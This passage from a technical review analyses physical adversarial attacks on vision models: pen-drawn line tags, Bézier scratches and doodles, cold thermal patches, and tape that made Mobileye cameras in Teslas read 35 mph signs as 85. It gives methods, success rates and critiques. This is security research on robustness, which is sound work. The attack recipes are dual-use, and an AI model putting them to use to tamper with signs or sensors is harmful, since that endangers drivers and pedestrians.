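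The actual rates are only slightly higher than those for independent lines, so much of the rise from 15.2 to 87.8 per cent could come from having more chances to hit a sensitive part of the picture. The rise alone is not evidence that combining lines has a special effect. The similar rates don't prove that the lines act independently, though, because some pictures are easier to attack than others and the program designs the lines to work together.

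The success rates also depend on what counts as a failure of the model. The smallest YOLOv8 classifier gives the correct top label for 66.6 per cent of ImageNet's validation pictures, and the largest for 78.4 per cent, so a change of label may only replace one wrong answer with another.

Targeted tags did much worse. A few black lines can cover or break up the features a classifier uses to recognise a dog, but making them resemble a chosen object, such as a teapot, is probably much harder. An attacker with a tag therefore has little control over which wrong label the model gives.

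### Four people and 320 collages

In the study of hand-drawn copies, four participants drew lines with a pen on 320 collages of printed photographs, using the digital versions as guides. Khachaturov and colleagues then scanned the marked collages and ran the classifier on the scans. As in the ballot experiments, scanning removes most capture variation, so the study mainly tests reproduction error. It also covers many separate copies, unlike the test of the 3D-printed turtle.

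Printing and scanning changed the class of 34.1 per cent of the unmarked pictures. Similarly, printing alone made some of the ballot models misread unaltered bubbles.

Hand-drawn copies changed the class in 46.2 per cent of cases when the program had used the ordinary loss and in 77.8 per cent when it had used the robust loss. Khachaturov and colleagues give percentages without counts, but these figures match 18 of 39 copies and 21 of 27, though other counts in the same ratios would also match. The last column of the table shows the range of true success rates that would fit the inferred counts at the 95 per cent level if every copy were independent.

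| Loss used in the design | Copies that changed the class | Inferred count | Range that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.2% | 18 of 39 | 32 to 61% |
| Robust | 77.8% | 21 of 27 | 59 to 89% |

If both kinds of tag were equally effective, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such studies. That calculation assumes that the copies are independent, but copies of the same picture are not. Everyone's copy may succeed on a photograph close to the boundary between two labels and fail on one that the model classifies with high confidence.

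In the extreme case where every design had four copies and all four always had the same outcome, the 66 copies would be worth only about 17 independent tests, and a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The true probability is probably between this figure and the earlier one. The results support the robust loss, but they give only a rough idea of how much it helps.

The rate for ordinary tags is also only 12 percentage points higher than the share of unmarked pictures that changed class through printing and scanning alone. Printing and scanning may therefore account for much of the apparent success, unless the count leaves out pictures that had already changed class. This problem affects the comparison between the two kinds of tag less, because people copied both kinds onto prints and the researchers scanned both.

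Tags with more lines did better on the digital pictures but worse on paper. One likely reason is that each extra line is another chance to make a copying mistake. Suppose each line has a 90 per cent chance of being accurate enough, and a tag works only if all its lines are. The table combines this assumption with the digital results.

| Lines in the tag | Works when copied exactly | All lines accurate enough | Works when copied by hand |
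|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.8% | 66% | 36% |
| 9 | 81.8% | 39% | 32% |
| 12 | 87.8% | 28% | 25% |

On these invented assumptions, four lines are best, although twelve work much better on a computer. If the person copying had a 95 per cent chance of placing each line correctly, the three hand-copied rates would be about 45, 52 and 47 per cent, and nine lines would be best. The best number of lines therefore depends on the person copying the tag as well as on the model. Copying errors should affect real tags less than in this example, which assumes that one misplaced line makes the whole tag fail.

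The result still gives some support to the idea that untrained people can reproduce a working tag. The participants had no special equipment, and most of their copies of the robust designs changed the model's answer. But they worked with the guide in front of them, on flat paper that already showed the photograph the program had used. Someone marking a real object would lack some of this help.

### Strips of tape and a paper cup

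Khachaturov and colleagues also tried tags on a real object, a paper cup, using strips of tape for the lines and placing some of them on the surface beside the cup. Tape has straight edges and an even width, so it avoids the gaps and wobbles of a pen line, but the person still has to put each strip in the right place at the right angle.

Every copy changed the model's label, whether the tag was designed with the ordinary loss or the robust loss, so the test can't show that robustness was needed. A harder test, with fewer strips or with deliberate errors of increasing size, could have shown when each kind of design began to fail.

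The starting label was also wrong, because the model had labelled the paper cup a beer glass before anyone added tape. The tags therefore replaced one wrong answer with another, rather than making the model misread an object it had recognised. The cup may also have been an easy target, if "beer glass" was only slightly more probable than other labels for drinking vessels. A small change to the picture can reverse the order of two labels with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.30, but it usually takes a much larger change if the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.01.

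Each tag is designed for one photograph, which matters more on a real object than on a flat print. The program places its lines in the picture rather than on the cup, so the tape fully matches the design only from the original camera position. Suppose the camera is 500 mm from the cup and one strip is 100 mm behind the cup. If the camera moves 50 mm sideways, that strip appears to move by about 8 mm relative to the cup. For a picture that covers 200 mm at the cup's distance, this is close to the 10 mm shift that the robust loss would simulate.

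A strip on the cup itself stays in place on its surface, but its shape in the picture changes with the camera angle. It may look straight from the front and curved from above. The robust loss doesn't directly simulate either effect, though a tag that still works when its lines are misplaced may also work when the camera moves slightly. A photograph with a different cup or background would need a new tag, or at least a new test of the old one.

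### Would random lines work as well?

Khachaturov and colleagues don't report a control test with random lines, so it is hard to tell how much of a tag's success comes from careful placement and how much from simply having black lines on the picture. Nine lines, each 100 pixels long and 3 pixels thick, would cover about 5 per cent of a YOLOv8 classifier's input, which might be enough to disturb a small model wherever the lines were.

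A fair control would use random lines with the same number, length and thickness as the designed ones. If nine random lines changed the label on 30 per cent of the digital pictures, the design would account for about 52 of the 81.8 percentage points. If they changed it on 75 per cent, the design would account for only about 7. Repeating the test on paper would show whether people need to copy the lines accurately.

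Other experiments show that patterns can disrupt classifiers without being fitted to each picture. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) covered photographs with partly transparent patterns of circles, diamonds or squares, like those in some CAPTCHAs. They tested pictures that all their models had labelled correctly. Circles at 20 per cent opacity made a ResNet model mislabel 20 per cent of these pictures, and circles at 50 per cent opacity made it mislabel 60 per cent.

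The effect varied greatly with the pattern and the model. Diamonds at 50 per cent opacity made ResNet mislabel 69 per cent of the pictures, but a large vision transformer, ViT-H-14, mislabelled only 7 per cent. Unlike a tag, these patterns cover the whole picture, and Jabary and colleagues had tuned their density and opacity in earlier tests. The results show why a control matters, but they don't provide the missing figure for a few random lines.

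Two findings from the study of hand-drawn copies suggest that placement matters. Robust designs did better than ordinary ones, although people drew both as black lines on printed photographs. Tags with more lines did worse on paper, but if placement didn't matter, they should have done better because they put more ink on the picture. Both findings come from a small study, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison with random lines would be.

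YOLOv8 may also have been a relatively easy target. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 classifiers on geometric patterns, random changes, image corruptions and other alterations, all made without access to the models. A later YOLO classifier, YOLO11m-cls, was among the more vulnerable. Attacks on the most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an average success rate of 10.3 per cent. Most of the tests counted only pictures that the model had labelled correctly before the change.

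Across the 36 models, the attacks' average success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, but by only about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data. YOLOv8's classifiers are small, with 2.7 to 57.4 million parameters, so the same tags might do less damage to a larger model. But unlike Khachaturov and colleagues, who used gradients to fit their tags to a model, Zimmerli and colleagues used ready-made patterns. A large model's resistance to those patterns is therefore only weak evidence that it would resist lines fitted to it.

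## Scratches and doodles: curves in place of straight lines

Hand-drawn curves give an attacker's search more shapes to try than straight lines do, but they are also harder to copy accurately. In *Adversarial Scratches*, Giulivi and colleagues search for thin curves that fool a black-box classifier, but they do not simulate copying errors. In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) design black curves with white-box access, simulate some copying errors during the search, and have people redraw the results.

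### How control points define a curve

Both studies use Bézier curves, which are smooth curves fixed by a few control points. With three control points P₀, P₁ and P₂, the curve consists of the points

B(t) = (1 − t)² P₀ + 2t(1 − t) P₁ + t² P₂

as t runs from 0 to 1. It starts at P₀, ends at P₂ and bends towards P₁, usually without reaching it.

For a Bézier curve with control points P₀ = (0, 0), P₁ = (50, 100) and P₂ = (100, 0), the weights at t = 0.5 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which give the point (50, 50). The same point can be found with a ruler. The midpoint between P₀ and P₁ is (25, 50), the midpoint between P₁ and P₂ is (75, 50), and the midpoint between those two is (50, 50). Any piece of a Bézier curve is also a Bézier curve, and this construction gives the control points of the first half, which are (0, 0), (25, 50) and (50, 50).

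A curve with two control points is a straight line, and each further point allows a more complicated shape. Giulivi and colleagues mostly use three points per curve, and Nara and Matsui use four.

If P₁ moves by 10 pixels, no part of a three-point curve moves by more than 5, because the weight on P₁ never exceeds 0.5. But someone copying the curve sees only the line, not the control points, and has to judge by eye how sharply it bends and where.

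### Two conditions for a deployable mark

Giulivi and colleagues count a mark as deployable only if it stays on the target object and forms one small, connected region. They require a single region because they consider it hardly feasible to place many separate marks accurately relative to one another.

Nine numbers describe each scratch: six coordinates for the control points and three values for the colour. Each colour value is either 0 or 255, so a scratch can have one of eight colours, including black and white. To test a scratch, the program does the following:

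1. It takes nine numbers from the search method and follows the resulting curve until it reaches the object.
2. It keeps the piece from there to the point where the curve leaves the object or reaches the limit on its length, and discards the rest. This is called clipping.
3. It draws the remaining piece on the digital photograph and asks the model for its probabilities.
4. It subtracts the highest probability of any wrong label from the probability of the correct one. A negative result means that the attack has worked.

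If the model gives the correct label 0.6 and the best wrong label 0.3, the score is 0.3. If a new scratch changes these to 0.40 and 0.45, the score is −0.05 and the search stops.

The search needs only these scores, not gradients. Giulivi and colleagues compared four gradient-free methods, with a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. Random search succeeded on 83.6 per cent of pictures, and the best method, which is related to genetic algorithms, on 97.9 per cent. Even the weakest method did fairly well, perhaps because the search covers so few numbers. Three scratches take 27 numbers to describe, while 400 freely chosen pixels and their colours take 2,000.

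### Scratches against square patches

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs. The success rate covers only pictures that the model had labelled correctly before a design was added. It is the share of those pictures for which the search found a design that produced any wrong label within 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Pixels it could change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
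| Three scratches | 399 | 97.9% |
| One scratch | 400 | 89.6% |
| One scratch | 50 | 55.8% |
| Best square patch | 400 | 79.5% |
| Any separate pixels | 400 | 99.9% |
| Any separate pixels | 50 | 83.9% |

Three scratches beat the best patch by 18 percentage points. However, scratches in different parts of a picture don't form one connected region, so they fail one of the two conditions for a deployable attack. A single scratch meets that condition and still beats the patch by 10 points. Giulivi and colleagues acknowledge that extra scratches make an attack harder to deploy, but consider up to five reasonable.

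The scratches in this test could also go anywhere in the picture, including the background. For a stricter test, Giulivi and colleagues outlined the signs by hand in more than 100 photographs of traffic signs and allowed changes only inside the outlines. Three scratches fooled the classifier on every picture, and a patch fooled it on 97.5 per cent. The scratches took a median of 6 queries and the patch took 195.

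A search can't learn much from six queries, so scratches placed almost at random must often have worked on these signs. If random scratches had the same chance of working on every sign, a median of six queries would imply a chance of about 11 per cent per attempt. But the average was 68 queries, so some signs were much harder than others. The pen study by Khachaturov and colleagues had no control with random lines, and where random marks often work, a careless copy may fool the model even if it has lost the original design.

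Shorter scratches are much weaker. Giulivi and colleagues suggest that a 50-pixel scratch, which covers about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, is too short to form an effective shape.

They also attacked Microsoft's online captioning service, which returned a caption and a confidence score. Within six attempts, three scratches on a photograph of a plane substantially changed the caption. This shows that the method can work on a commercial system, but they tried only one picture and uploaded it as a file, so they didn't test scratches drawn by hand.

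### Do the bends help?

Giulivi and colleagues repeated the ImageNet attack with straight lines of the same maximum length. Straight lines succeeded on 96.3 per cent of pictures, and curves with three control points succeeded on 97.9 per cent. Curves with four or five control points did no better, at 97.6 and 97.3 per cent.

Other studies have found larger differences. Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier form of the method in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*. Two curves fooled a classifier on 70 of 100 ImageNet photographs, and two straight lines fooled it on 33. On the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, another collection, one curve succeeded on 66 per cent and one straight line on 61 per cent, but the curves covered 4.1 per cent of the picture and the lines only 2.6 per cent. Some of the curves' advantage may therefore come from covering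 more of the picture.

Hu and Shi (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Curves*, compared shapes drawn on thermal images of pedestrians. Two Bézier curves hid 94.8 per cent of the pedestrians the detector had found without them, and two straight lines hid 76.1 per cent. A circle hid 97.2 per cent, although Hu and Shi call the Bézier curve the most effective shape.

Bending the lines made little difference with the more effective search that Giulivi and colleagues used. An attacker who plans to mark a real object by hand would therefore lose little by using straight lines, which are easier to copy.

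### Filtering out thin lines

Giulivi and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning a picture before the model receives it. The first, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the middle one of the nine values in the 3 by 3 square around it. A straight line one pixel wide covers at most three of the nine, so the middle value normally comes from the background and the line disappears. A vertical line two pixels wide survives because it covers six of the nine pixels in a square centred on one of its own. The second, JPEG compression, shrinks image files by discarding fine detail.

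The table gives the share of successfully attacked pictures that the model labelled correctly after cleaning, and the model's accuracy on unmarked pictures.

| Cleaning method | Attacked pictures recovered | Accuracy on unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76.7% |
| Median filter | 77.1% | 73.0% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 41.4% | 74.4% |
| JPEG, quality 99 | 25.7% | 76.1% |

Giulivi and colleagues argue that the median filter's recovery rate justifies losing 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Whether it does depends on how common attacks are. The filter raises accuracy on scratched pictures by about 58 points (0.767 × 0.979 × 0.771), so if all errors matter equally, it improves overall accuracy only when more than about 6 in every 100 pictures are scratched.

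Recovery rates also vary between experiments. Jere and colleagues found that a median filter recovered all their scratched ImageNet pictures but only 48 per cent of their CIFAR-10 pictures. In their tests, JPEG compression recovered none of the ImageNet pictures.

### Are thin scratches really deployable?

The scratches are one pixel wide in the model's input image, so they fade quickly with distance. On a sign 600 mm wide that fills 200 pixels, an ordinary marker pen draws a line about one pixel wide. From four times as far away, the same line is only a quarter of a pixel wide. A thicker line would stay visible from farther away, but it would no longer be the design that the search tested.

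The search doesn't allow for copying errors either. If someone draws a one-pixel line one pixel too far to the side, the copy shares no pixels with the design. It may still work, since neural networks combine neighbouring pixels, but Giulivi and colleagues did not test this. They write that someone could in principle apply their scratches with a marker or spray paint, but all their tests used digital pictures, each showing a single view. They leave changes in pose, light and background to future work. Their definition of "deployable" covers where a mark lies and how compact it is, but not whether a person can draw a copy that works.

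Adding copying errors to the search wouldn't require access to the model's internals. The attacker could score each candidate on ten randomly shifted copies instead of one. This would take ten times as many queries per candidate, but the median on ImageNet was only 27 queries, far below the limit of 10,000.

### Simulating a misplaced doodle

Nara and Matsui trained two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, to 92 and 95 per cent accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. Their attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success. They avoided ImageNet because it has so many similar classes that such an attack could be too easy.

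Each doodle consists of one or three black curves, 1.5 pixels wide. One curve has eight coordinates and three curves have 24. As in the pen study, a differentiable rasteriser lets the program use gradients to adjust them. At each update, the program does the following:

1. It makes ten copies of the doodle, each randomly shifted, rotated and scaled, and draws them on ten copies of the photograph.
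2. It adjusts the coordinates to lower the model's confidence in the correct label across the ten pictures.
3. It tests the adjusted doodle with ten new random transformations. If the model gives the correct label for any of them, the doodle fails the check and the search continues.
4. If the doodle passes and is the smallest so far, the program saves it.

To shrink the doodle, the program adds a penalty for the share of the picture covered in ink. It does this only after a doodle has passed, because Nara and Matsui found that the search often failed if the penalty applied from the start. The program makes up to 10,000 updates and, if nothing passes, starts again from new random curves, up to three times in all. One run takes about half an hour on a single graphics processor.

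The transformations move the doodle but not the photograph, so they simulate copying errors rather than a change of camera position. Because they move all the curves together, they account for someone copying the whole pattern correctly but in the wrong place, which the robust loss in the pen study largely does not. They don't account for errors in individual curves, such as bending one too sharply or drawing it too far from the next.

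### What passing ten trials guarantees

Nara and Matsui describe their goal as a doodle that works under every random transformation. The program can test only a sample of these transformations, and ten trials are too few to rule out a doodle that often fails. A doodle that works under 90 per cent of transformations passes ten independent trials with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

| Share of transformations under which the doodle works | Chance of passing ten trials |
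|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.001 |

The program also repeats the check at every update, which gives weak designs many chances to pass by luck. If it tries 100 similar doodles that each work for 70 per cent of transformations, the chance that at least one passes is about 94 per cent. The program saves the smallest doodle that passes, and smaller doodles are probably more fragile, so it may well save one of these lucky designs.

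Testing each finished doodle on a large new set of transformations, as Athalye and colleagues did with their flat images, would correct for this. Nara and Matsui instead had people copy the finished doodles. This tests more directly whether a copy works, but it doesn't measure how large an error each design tolerates.

### Twenty people redraw the doodles

For each setting in the table, the search started with 400 photographs that the model had labelled correctly. Nara and Matsui recruited 20 people aged 32 to 68 to redraw the successful doodles. Each person redrew a different share freehand over the photographs, using an image editor on their own computer or tablet. Eleven used Microsoft Paint.

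| Model and number of curves | Doodles that worked as designed | Copies that worked | Share of copies that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one curve | 64 of 400 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50, three curves | 247 of 400 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32, one curve | 53 of 400 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32, three curves | 171 of 400 | 131 | 77% |

In total, 426 of the 535 copies (80 per cent) worked. The search failed more often than the copying did. With one curve, it failed to find a working doodle for more than 80 per cent of the photographs. When photographs with failed searches are included, people could fool ResNet-50 with three curves on 208 of 400, or 52 per cent.

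In the pen study, tags with more lines did worse on paper. Here, copies of three-curve doodles worked at least as often as copies of single curves. This may be because the check rejects designs that fail when the whole pattern moves slightly, however many curves they have. The differences in success rate between one and three curves are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

Each person copied different doodles, so the results don't show whether some people copied better than others or how much two copies of the same doodle would differ. But because there were hundreds of copies, the results give a much more reliable estimate of the average than the pen study's percentages do.

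### The same test without simulated errors

The clearest evidence that simulating errors helps comes from an earlier version of the paper, in which Nara and Matsui attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They took one photograph of each of ten animals and tried to make CLIP label it as each of the other nine, which gave 90 targeted attacks. Each doodle had six curves. The transformations imitated changes in perspective, and the search didn't penalize inked area. The people redrawing the doodles didn't know the intended label or which search had produced each one.

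| Search | Doodles that worked as designed | Copies that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Without random transformations | 81 of 90 | 23 (28%) |
| With random transformations | 76 of 90 | 50 (66%) |

Simulating errors led to five fewer successes on the computer but 27 more among the copies. All 90 attacks use the same ten photographs, so the outcomes aren't fully independent, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

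Nara and Matsui also checked whether people had copied the robust doodles more accurately. The average difference between design and copy was 0.096 for doodles designed without transformations and 0.089 for those designed with them, and the doodles covered 7.7 and 7.3 per cent of the picture respectively. The copying errors were about equal, and the robust designs tolerated them better.

These figures also show how inaccurate a copy can be and still work. If the differences are shares of the whole picture, as the inked areas are, and the copies used as much ink as the designs, only about two fifths of the ink in a typical copy lay on the designed lines. The copies may still have looked good, because a thin line loses all overlap if it is off by just its own width.

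Hand-drawn marks can also produce a chosen wrong label, which the straight-line tags rarely did. But CLIP's options were limited to ten animals, and six long curves are a lot to draw. On a standard set of ImageNet pictures, targeted doodles worked in 66 of 100 cases against ResNet-50 and 76 of 100 against CLIP, but these doodles were not redrawn by hand.

### Why some copies fail

Nara and Matsui studied the failures with Grad-CAM, which maps the areas of a picture that most influence a classifier's answer. The map for a successful copy was usually similar to the map for the original doodle, but when a copy failed, the important area had often moved. In one successful example, a doodle covered the part of a crab that the classifier normally relied on. The classifier then relied on a leg, which looked like an ant's, and labelled the crab an ant.

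This suggests that a small copying error can matter if it uncovers a part of the object the doodle was meant to hide. But the maps may partly reflect the failure instead of explaining it. If each map shows the evidence for the label the model chose, a failed copy's map is for "crab" and the original's is for "ant", so they would probably differ whatever caused the failure. Nara and Matsui show examples but don't measure how often the area moves. A better test would be to redraw only the part of a failed copy that uncovered the object and check whether the wrong label returned.

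### Other models and other photographs

To test transfer, Nara and Matsui tried the hand-drawn copies that had fooled one classifier on the other, leaving out photographs that the second classifier mislabelled even without a doodle. The table shows the share that also fooled the second classifier.

| Designed on, then tested on | Curves | Without random transformations | With random transformations |
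|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, then ViT-B/32 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, then ViT-B/32 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/32, then ResNet-50 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/32, then ResNet-50 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Simulating copying errors made doodles more likely to transfer, but the transfer rate stayed below 30 per cent in every case. With three curves, 52 per cent of photographs had a hand-drawn copy that fooled ResNet-50, and 24 per cent of those copies also fooled ViT-B/32. An attacker who could test only on ResNet-50 would therefore fool both models on about one photograph in eight.

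Some doodles suggested rules that a person could follow without copying a design. After seeing one doodle, Nara and Matsui drew three small circles on other photographs of helicopters, and ResNet-50 labelled the helicopters aeroplanes. Drawing one line on a wrench similarly produced the label "umbrella". If such rules worked reliably, anyone with a pen could use them once someone with access to a model had found them.

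So far the evidence is a handful of successful examples, with no count of how often the rules fail. The rules may also be narrow. In the earlier version of the paper, Nara and Matsui found that two strokes on a bird's head and a triangle with two lines inside it on the body made CLIP label several birds as butterflies. A simple sketch of a butterfly did not work, nor did the same strokes drawn at a different angle.

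### From screens to real objects

People copied all the doodles on screens. An image editor lets them zoom in, undo a bad line and get the exact black they choose, and nobody photographs the result with a camera. Nara and Matsui leave tests on real objects to future work.

Other researchers have put curved marks on people, using cut or shaped materials instead of pens. Hu and Shi placed cold patches, which look dark to a thermal camera, inside a person's clothing in the shape of two Bézier curves. Their black-box search allowed for changes in viewpoint and brightness and for slight errors in position. In physical tests at seven distances, the patches hid the wearer from the YOLOv3 detector in an average of 67.2 per cent of cases, with 28 per cent at 5.4 metres and 100 per cent at 7.8 metres. The rate in digital tests was 94.8 per cent.

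*Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of cold patches with curved edges and simulates how clothing wrinkles. The patches hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 92.6 per cent of cases. Simulating wrinkles may have helped, but the patches' shape and the camera also changed between the two studies.

Comparing digital and physical results doesn't isolate the effect of imperfect copying here. In the later study, the attack worked better on real people than in the main digital test, where it hid 62.4 per cent of pedestrians from the same type of detector. Real patches can't be more accurate than the designs they copy, so the difference must come from the pictures used in each test. Hu and Shi point out that their physical photographs had simple backgrounds and similar-looking pedestrians, while the digital collection was much more varied.

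## Tape on a speed limit sign, and later tests on production cars

In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a strip of tape on a sign had misled the camera of a production car. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work on advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). Most researchers who attacked signs used models they had trained or downloaded themselves, and the volunteers in the doodle study drew on screens.

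### From four stickers to one strip

The researchers began by reproducing published attacks, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. They used a webcam and their own classifier to design stickers that made the classifier identify a stop sign as an "Added Lane" sign. They then turned to speed limit signs, because cars of the time didn't yet act on stop signs, but some read speed limits with a camera from Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers.

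The webcam classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45 mph when the researchers added stickers designed to fool it. It still read the sign correctly when they covered part of the sign or put stickers in random places. The study of hand-drawn tags had no such control. However, McAfee shows its control in a video and doesn't say how many random arrangements the team tried.

The team next showed a stickered 35 mph sign to two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose Mobileye cameras used the EyeQ3 chip. They had designed the stickers without access to the camera's software, so the attack had to transfer to a system they hadn't designed it on. The attack worked almost immediately, and the cars read the sign as 85. McAfee calls the result highly reproducible but leaves the details of the tests to a separate document.

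The sign was misread as 45 on the webcam and as 85 in the car. If the stickers were the same, the car did not make the error they were designed to cause. The researchers then reduced the stickers from four to one short strip of black electrical tape to find out when the attack would fail, but the camera still read 85.

### Why one strip might be enough

The strip probably worked by making the 3 look like an 8. If so, the person placing the tape can judge the result by looking at the digit, whereas nobody can tell by eye whether a copy of a computed design will work. Small errors in position or angle should then matter little, because people and machines both have to read 8s in slightly different shapes.

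McAfee didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a slightly misplaced strip should still make the camera read 85, while the same amount of tape elsewhere on the sign should not. Other digits that differ by a small mark should be easy to confuse too, and the same strip should mislead cameras from other makers. A test that moved the strip in small steps would measure how inaccurately the strip could be copied and still work.

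*bAdvertisement* (2022) gives this explanation some support. The researchers hid a speed limit sign in a printed lottery advertisement by changing one of the winning numbers from 35 to 30. They chose 30 because their camera, a Mobileye 630 PRO, recognises 30 km/h signs but not 35 km/h ones. The camera accepted the number as a real road sign. The number seems to have fooled the camera just by looking like a sign, without any pattern computed from a model's gradients.

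Computed designs can cover much more of a sign and still fail. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used RP2, the method of Eykholt and colleagues, to design two printed bars that covered about 19 per cent of a real 35 mph sign. Four classifiers, given photographs of the sign from four distances, still read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases. After a new kind of training, they were right in 12 of 16. The classifiers were different models from the one in the Teslas, and the bars were designed using yet other models, so we can't conclude from the comparison that resemblance made the difference.

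### What the car did with the wrong number

A wrong number on the dashboard doesn't by itself make a car speed up, but in the Teslas, a driver could tap a lever twice to set the cruise control to the speed limit that the car had read. McAfee found that this seemed to work only with the first version of the feature. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reports that the attack needed a particular sequence of events, in which the driver turned on the assistance feature and the car encountered the altered sign.

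The 50 miles per hour in the title of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* is the difference between the two limits, not the speed gained in the demonstration. The driver braked well before the car reached 85. Stumpf (2020) reports in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the car was moving slowly when the driver switched on the cruise control, and that the test ended at 50 mph. Stumpf adds that the cruise control also responds to the car in front, so the tape couldn't make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic.

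The hardware was already old, since Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016. Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 vulnerable Teslas had been built. Up to 5.7 million vehicles from various makers may have had the EyeQ3 chip, but he knew of no such test on the other makes. Even if their cameras misread the sign in the same way, those cars would speed up only if their cruise control used the reading.

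McAfee also tried the attack on a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera. The strip didn't appear to mislead the camera, though the team describes its testing as very limited. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time", and Steve Povolny, who led the research group, told Beene it was "quite improbable" that anyone would use the attack before cars were truly autonomous.

### Would a driver misread the sign too?

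Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also fool a human driver. According to MIT Technology Review, Mobileye didn't consider this kind of trick an attack. The company also said that the camera was meant to assist a driver, and that autonomous cars would check their cameras against other sources, such as maps built with data from many vehicles.

If drivers also read 85, the altered sign is closer to ordinary tampering than to an adversarial example. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had changed it, but they could have read it as either 35 or 85. Stumpf says that the team looked for changes that would leave the sign easy for people to read as 35, but neither side reports a test with drivers.

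A laboratory experiment supports a weaker form of Mobileye's claim. It shows that people can often see what misled a machine, but not that they would make the same mistake. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), the researchers showed people 100 distorted digits that a neural network had misread and asked which digit they thought the machine had seen. Of the participants, 89 per cent picked the machine's answer more often than chance, and agreement was above chance for 73 per cent of the images. But participants could not choose the digit's true identity. That left nine options and made chance 11 per cent, so people could beat chance and still disagree with the machine most of the time.

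A fair test of Mobileye's reply would show drivers the taped sign for a second or two, at the size it appears from an approaching car, and ask them the speed limit. Even those who read 85 might not act on it. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* argues that nearly all drivers would at least suspect a mistake, whereas the Tesla accelerated toward the new speed. A car could check for such mistakes by comparing the reading with a map or with the last limit it read.

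Mobileye's point about maps is a good answer for cars that have such checks, but many may not. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. At least 13 of the brands offered camera-based sign recognition, and for 12 of those 13 the survey found no evidence that the car combined the camera with another source. Manuals may leave out such details, but the survey gives no reason to assume that a map would catch the error.

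### Printed signs on a test track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues tested a production car before McAfee did. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), they drove a car past printed speed limit signs on a test track in Israel. They designed the signs using their own classifiers and expectation over transformation, and penalised colours other than grey so that the alterations would look like wear or sun damage.

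The researchers had no access to the car's software and expected fewer than 5 per cent of their designs to transfer. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they showed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a second classifier. A design passed if the classifier misclassified the altered sign in more than 90 per cent of the positions from which it classified the unaltered sign correctly. About 100 designs passed. The researchers chose some of these by eye and printed them at full size.

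The team drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the car's readings from its internal data network. About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car. That percentage covers only designs that had passed the selection, so it is a poor guide to how often a typical design would work. If the team had printed 30 signs, 12 successes would be 0.8 per cent of the original 1,500 designs, although some of the rejected ones might have worked too.

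Some signs made the car's sign reader freeze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues also counted as a success. They counted an ignored sign as a failure, since ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. The 40 per cent is therefore not the rate at which the car displayed the chosen wrong limit.

The successful signs worked on almost every lap, in changing light and from different positions in the lane, so success depended much more on the sign than on the conditions of a particular drive. This helps an attacker who can test a finished sign on the right car. The method is little help to someone with a pen, because it needs full-size prints with fine grey shading, and the selection needs equipment and a second model.

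### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues ran a broader test on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, so one could do both. The researchers don't reveal which result belongs to which car.

The attacks were all hiding attacks, meant to stop the car from detecting a sign at all. Wang and colleagues used RP2 and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They designed attacks with each method on two publicly available detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Three methods, two detectors and five pairings of a car with a sign made 30 combinations. The researchers had to rebuild all three methods because the original code had not been released. On research models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better.

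They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The cars recognised the unmarked signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign and two hid it on all three drives, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent when their attacks transferred to other models.

Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car. One used RP2, which had the lowest transfer rate of the three methods in the original papers, at 18.9 per cent. FTE had the highest, at 89.8 per cent, and its inventors had reported success on an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars tested. Success on research models was therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on a car.

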